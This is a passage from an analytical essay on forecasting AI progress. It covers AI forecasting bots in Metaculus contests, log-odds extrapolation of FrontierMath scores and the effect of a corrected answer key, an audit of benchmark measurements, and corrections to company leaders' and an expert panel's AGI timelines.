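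However, copying can't explain the Metaculus results, because the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Good Judgment wrote that Metaculus's professionals had been winning all their contests "by a large margin", but that was not true of either season in 2026. Good Judgment's complaint about the 2024 baseline is stronger. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

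Rankings in open contests should be read with some care. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in its spring 2026 cup, which puts it in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those, in the lower half. Stories about trading profits call for more care, because the many people who lose money are less likely to talk about it. For example, Alexander met the founder of a forecasting company who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, which may be true.

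Combining forecasts helps only when the forecasts are good. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the best ten. Many of the weaker bots presumably made similar mistakes. An institution that uses a dozen AI systems built on the same few models may therefore get fewer independent forecasts than it thinks.

All these contests use questions that resolve within weeks or months. They show that AI systems can serve as a check on short-term forecasts, but they provide little evidence about forecasts for 2040. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, and asks whether it does as well on unusual ones.

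Governments often need answers to conditional questions, such as what will happen if they adopt a policy. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions with an "if" in them. Even a correct answer to such a question may not show what causes the outcome. Suppose forecasters think a recession is more likely if the opposition wins the next election. The opposition may be likelier to win because the economy is already weak, in which case its victory would not cause the recession. To separate cause from correlation, a forecaster has to hold fixed the state of the economy and every other factor that matters. Ten yes/no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system.

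Nobody can rerun an election to test what caused its result, so the institute is testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in which a player builds a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, then compare the system's forecast of the effect with the actual effect. Alexander admits that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the hope is that the gap in performance between ordinary and causal questions is similar in both.

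AI forecasters seem to make the same error as humans when they predict AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and OpenAI's models solved one in September. Some specialists don't think this reveals a special problem. If there is one, the AI forecasters' prompts may contribute to it. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most tournament questions but bad advice for predicting results on a benchmark like FrontierMath.

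## Applying the corrections to an AI forecast

The best score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Suppose someone then wanted to forecast the score for September 2026. Giving extra weight to the status quo, as Metaculus recommends to its bots, would have kept the forecast not far above 40%. The history of solar power and of earlier AI benchmarks suggests continuing the trend instead, but the forecaster then has to choose a scale on which to extend it.

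On the percentage scale, the score rose by 38.7 points in twelve months. Nine more months at that rate would add 29 points, bringing the score to about 70%.

On the log-odds scale, the forecast takes four steps:

1. Turn each score p into odds, p/(1 − p). A score of 2% is 2/98, or 0.0204, and a score of 40.7% is 40.7/59.3, or 0.686.
2. Divide the later odds by the earlier. They grew 33.6-fold in twelve months.
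3. Scale that growth to nine months. 33.6^(9/12) is about 14.
4. Multiply and turn the result back into a score. 0.686 × 14 is about 9.6, and 9.6/10.6 is just over 90%.

Multiplying the odds by the same factor each month moves the forecast an equal distance on the log-odds scale. Todd reports that the actual score was 94%. The log-odds forecast was about four points too low, and the straight-line forecast was about 24 points too low. But the forecaster could reasonably have started from a different score, and Epoch AI corrected the benchmark before September.

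### Choosing the starting score

A forecaster could start instead from o3's 24%, also from December 2024. From there, the odds only slightly more than doubled by the end of 2025, from 0.316 to 0.686, and the same four steps give 55% for September 2026.

OpenAI claimed that o3 scored 25% on a benchmark, but when it released the model in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it independently and got about 10% (Gülen 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). The two scores aren't directly comparable because, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the released model was smaller than the one OpenAI had shown in December, and the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290 in between.

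| Starting score | Growth in the odds to the end of 2025 | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, December 2024 | 33.6-fold in 12 months | 91% |
| 10%, released o3, April 2025 | 6.2-fold in 8.5 months | 83% |
| 24%, o3 as announced, December 2024 | 2.2-fold in 12 months | 55% |

A forecaster could reasonably leave out the 24%, because it came from a company testing a model that nobody outside could buy. But dropping it only after seeing that it spoils the forecast is cherry-picking, as compilers of famous wrong predictions do. It is better to decide first which scores count, for example only independent tests of released models, and then fit a line through all of them. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it can't show that one of them is unusual.

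### A corrected answer key

On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed five. The 40.7% at the end of 2025 came from the old version, and the 94% from the new one.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35.4% on the old version of Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, and 72.5% on the corrected version. Many of the errors had therefore probably marked right answers as wrong. Digital Applied, a consultancy, took the two figures from different reports, but it also quotes Epoch AI as finding higher scores across the board.

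GPT-5.5's score, expressed as odds, rose from 0.548 to 2.64, a factor of 4.8. If the same factor holds for the main set, the end-of-2025 score of 40.7% would have been about 77% on the new version. The log-odds forecast for September would then have been 98% instead of 90%, above the actual 94%. Progress on the log-odds scale from the end of 2025 to September would have been about 60% as fast as in the previous year.

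This conversion is rough, since it comes from one model on about forty of the hardest problems, but it removes most of the forecast's apparent success. The 90% forecast came close to 94% partly because a more generous answer key made up for slower progress. The log-odds scale still did better than the straight line, which would have passed 100% on the new version.

Errors in the old version may also have limited how high a model could score. If all 128 flawed problems had marked right answers as wrong, no model could have scored above 57%, and a forecast of 90% on that version could not have come true. Nobody could have known this at the end of 2025, because early reviews had found errors in only about one in twenty problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the record on the old version as 50%.

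The same article also tests whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath answers inflated its model's score. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and holds the answers to most of the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose answers OpenAI had and 42% of those that Epoch AI had withheld, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### The 2026 audit of AI measurements

The problem extends beyond FrontierMath. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected public records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and checked whether those records could support the forecasts people make from them.

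One check concerned METR's time horizon, which METR has revised. Seven systems have scores on both versions. Costa plotted the new scores against the old on logarithmic scales and found a slope of 1.21. The slope would be 1 if the revision had multiplied every score by the same constant. At 1.21, a trend that doubles every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the systems. Someone who joined old scores to new ones could mistake this for faster progress. The slope is uncertain because there are only seven systems, and its 95% range is 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion reliably would take about 31 systems tested on both versions.

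A similar comparison gives the log-odds scale some support. Six systems have scores on both the MMLU exam benchmark and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 on the log-odds scale, close to the 1 that a constant shift would give, and 1.31 on the percentage scale. But six systems are too few to rule out a distortion of 20%, and MMLU-Pro has different questions, so it is not simply the same exam marked more strictly.

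Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive results came from METR's time-horizon programme, which makes the collection about as varied as one drawn equally from two sources. If METR's choice of tasks is unrepresentative, all 52 results share that fault, even though they lie on a smooth curve. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and a public estimate of training compute, so forecasts that predict ability from computing power depend on very few cases. None of the selected closed models released in 2026 had a compute estimate.

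Costa selected the sample, and AI companies have private data that may be much better. Still, the audit's recommendations are easy to apply. A dated forecast should state the benchmark's version and how the forecaster linked it to earlier ones, the exact model, tools and computing budget behind each score, and how independent the sources are. It should also include a test, fixed in advance, against past data. The 90% forecast for FrontierMath would have met almost none of these conditions.

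### A company leader's date

In January 2026 Dario Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This forecast has no score to extrapolate, so reference class forecasting is the useful correction. By Todd's rule, events take one to three times as long as leaders say. Six months then becomes July 2026 to July 2027, and twelve months becomes January 2027 to January 2029. The corrected forecast therefore spans two and a half years, from July 2026 to January 2029, while Amodei's spans six months.

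Even this range may be too narrow, because predictions that have not yet come true are hard to count. Suppose a forecaster collects five past predictions. Three came true after 1, 1.5 and 2.5 times the predicted wait, and two are still outstanding after 3 and 5 times. The median is 1.5 if the forecaster counts only the first three, but 2.5 if the other two are included as "at least" 3 and 5. Flyvbjerg's railways were finished projects, whereas a list of AI predictions always includes some that are still outstanding and already late.

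The choice of reference class also matters. By its own measurements, OpenAI met its goal of building an AI research intern on time. Herbert Simon's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he expected. The two belong in different classes because OpenAI had set a target and could direct money and staff towards it, while Simon was predicting what a whole field would do. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives Moore's law as an example of a forecast that turned into a target. The semiconductor industry planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Amodei's remark is more like Simon's prediction than OpenAI's goal, which is a reason to use the later part of the range.

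Todd's one-to-three rule also comes mostly from forecasts of capability, not adoption. Someone who uses it to decide when a bank will need fewer programmers is correcting a capability forecast when they need an adoption forecast. Hospitals would have made a similar mistake if they had stopped training radiologists.

### Adoption and economic growth

The expert panel expects AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030. So far, only one outcome can be used to correct this forecast. The panel forecast 4% of work tasks for the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. If tasks and hours are close enough to compare, raising the 18% in the same proportion gives 26%, and raising it by the same amount on the log-odds scale gives 24%.

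Neither number is very reliable, because a single outcome shows the direction of the error but not how much such errors vary. Forecasts of hydrogen and carbon capture, which also depended on many people and firms adopting a technology, were far too high. A sensible forecaster might choose a number slightly above 18% and a much wider range.

There are no relevant outcomes yet for economic growth, and there won't be for some time. Suppose growth in any one year typically differs from its long-run average by two percentage points. The average over n years is then uncertain by about 2/√n points. The forecasters surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 2.5% a year, against 2.0% in typical official projections. That half-point gap would be twice the uncertainty only after 64 years of data. Distinguishing 2.5% growth from the 4% that experts expected under very rapid AI progress would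 take about seven years.

The alternative is a reference class of earlier technologies, but people disagree about which ones belong in it. The RAND review compares electricity, which took decades to raise factory productivity, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, and notes that very capable AI systems might help firms install them. The electricity comparison suggests effects in the 2040s or later, while the ChatGPT comparison suggests much earlier ones. For this reason, RAND rates forecasts of economic impact as a weak signal.

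### Why one multiplier won't work

Adjusting every AI forecast by the same percentage can leave large errors in place, as the AI Digest survey shows. The same people answered its seven numerical questions, which all covered the same year. By Epoch AI's figures, the outcome divided by the median forecast was 0.3 for public concern about technology, between 0.9 and 1.3 for the five benchmarks, and 1.9 for company revenue. The geometric mean of the seven ratios is 0.99, so multiplying every forecast by it would have left the errors almost unchanged.

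A separate multiplier for each kind of question would be better, but multipliers go out of date. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected the mistakes that made his early forecasts too low, so raising his later forecasts to allow for those mistakes would have corrected for them twice.

Larger groups have revised their forecasts too. The median Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the question's criteria are easier to meet than those in most definitions of AGI. The 2020 forecast may have been far too late, but that is little evidence about whether the 2026 forecast is wrong.

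Forecasters also revise their estimates in both directions. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. By August 2026 he had moved it earlier again.

Benchmarks also become less useful for forecasting as scores approach the maximum. If the odds on FrontierMath kept growing 33.6-fold a year, the score would rise from 94% in September 2026 to 99.8% a year later. That forecast could be correct but uninformative, because the problems all have known answers and a model that solves them all can't score any higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on Tier 4, a separate and harder set. In the same month, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a replacement made up of 68 unsolved problems. A correction learned from the old benchmark's scores has no clear meaning on the new one, which requires proofs of open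 problems.

### The expert panel's 2050

In the panel's April and May 2026 survey, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the experts put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying by that 80% gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, and the chance reaches 50% around 2057. The calculation is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other, but it corrects the common mistake of ignoring the condition. It also moves the date later, whereas most criticism of the panel would move it earlier.

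Past errors do justify changing some of the panel's nearer forecasts. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks, with 80% success, by 2030. If the horizon is six hours at the end of 2026, as Todd forecast, and then doubles every seven months, it will reach eight hours by about the end of March 2027. The panel had just underestimated progress on the same measure, when its forecast for the end of 2026 was nearly met within weeks, so 2027 is a better forecast than 2030. The 2027 forecast still depends on METR's choice of tasks and is subject to any distortion from METR's revision.

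The panel's error on FrontierMath is only a crude guide to correcting its 2050 date for AGI. In 2025 the panel expected the benchmark to reach 75% in 2030, about five years away, and it got there in about one. Dividing the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 by five would give 2031. But part of that year's rise came from the corrected answer key. More importantly, solving set problems is only one part of the panel's definition of AGI, which also covers cost and every mainly non-physical occupation. Most of the panel must then agree that AGI exists.

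Suppose part of the 24-year wait is for abilities that benchmarks can measure, and that this part passes three times as fast as the panel expects. The rest, which covers reliability, cost, unusual occupations and agreement, takes as long as the panel expects.

| Years of the wait that benchmarks can measure | Corrected wait | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 24 | 21 years | 2047 |
| 12 of 24 | 16 years | 2042 |
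| 20 of 24 | 11 years | 2037 |

Nobody knows the split, and the factor of three is only an illustration. Faster progress on the measurable part might also shorten the rest, for example if AI systems helped to design cheaper ones. Or the rest might take longer than the panel expects, as it did with driverless cars. The AI Digest survey doesn't help to choose between these possibilities, because people who expected human-level machines early and people who expected them late had forecast the year's benchmarks about equally well.

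*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reaches a similar judgement about AGI dates in general. Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND researchers directed and checked it. No AGI forecast can be scored yet, so nobody has a track record on the question, and accuracy on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. The review treats specific dates as weak signals and the shift towards earlier dates as a strong one, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved that way.

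That second rating may be too high. The people behind all three methods watch the same benchmark results and model releases, and Costa's count shows how few sources some of those results come from. The review also warns that forecasters share social networks, which can lead them to make the same errors. Its ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts.

The evidence therefore supports moving the panel's distribution earlier, but not by any particular number of years. It does not support replacing 2050 with 2031, or with a company leader's 2027. If the measurable abilities keep arriving sooner than the panel expects and nothing else gets slower, the panel's 25% chance by 2039 is too low.

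The RAND review suggests deciding in advance which events should force a larger change in the forecast. Its examples are AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Both are closer to the panel's definition than a mathematics score is, and a forecaster could write down now how far each would move the date. Others could then check the forecaster's numbers for consistency. For example, a forecaster might give 40% by 2050, and expect to raise that to 70% if AI completes a multi-week project by 2030 and lower it to 30% if it doesn't. Those numbers are consistent only if the forecaster thinks AI has a one-in-four chance of completing such a project by 2030.
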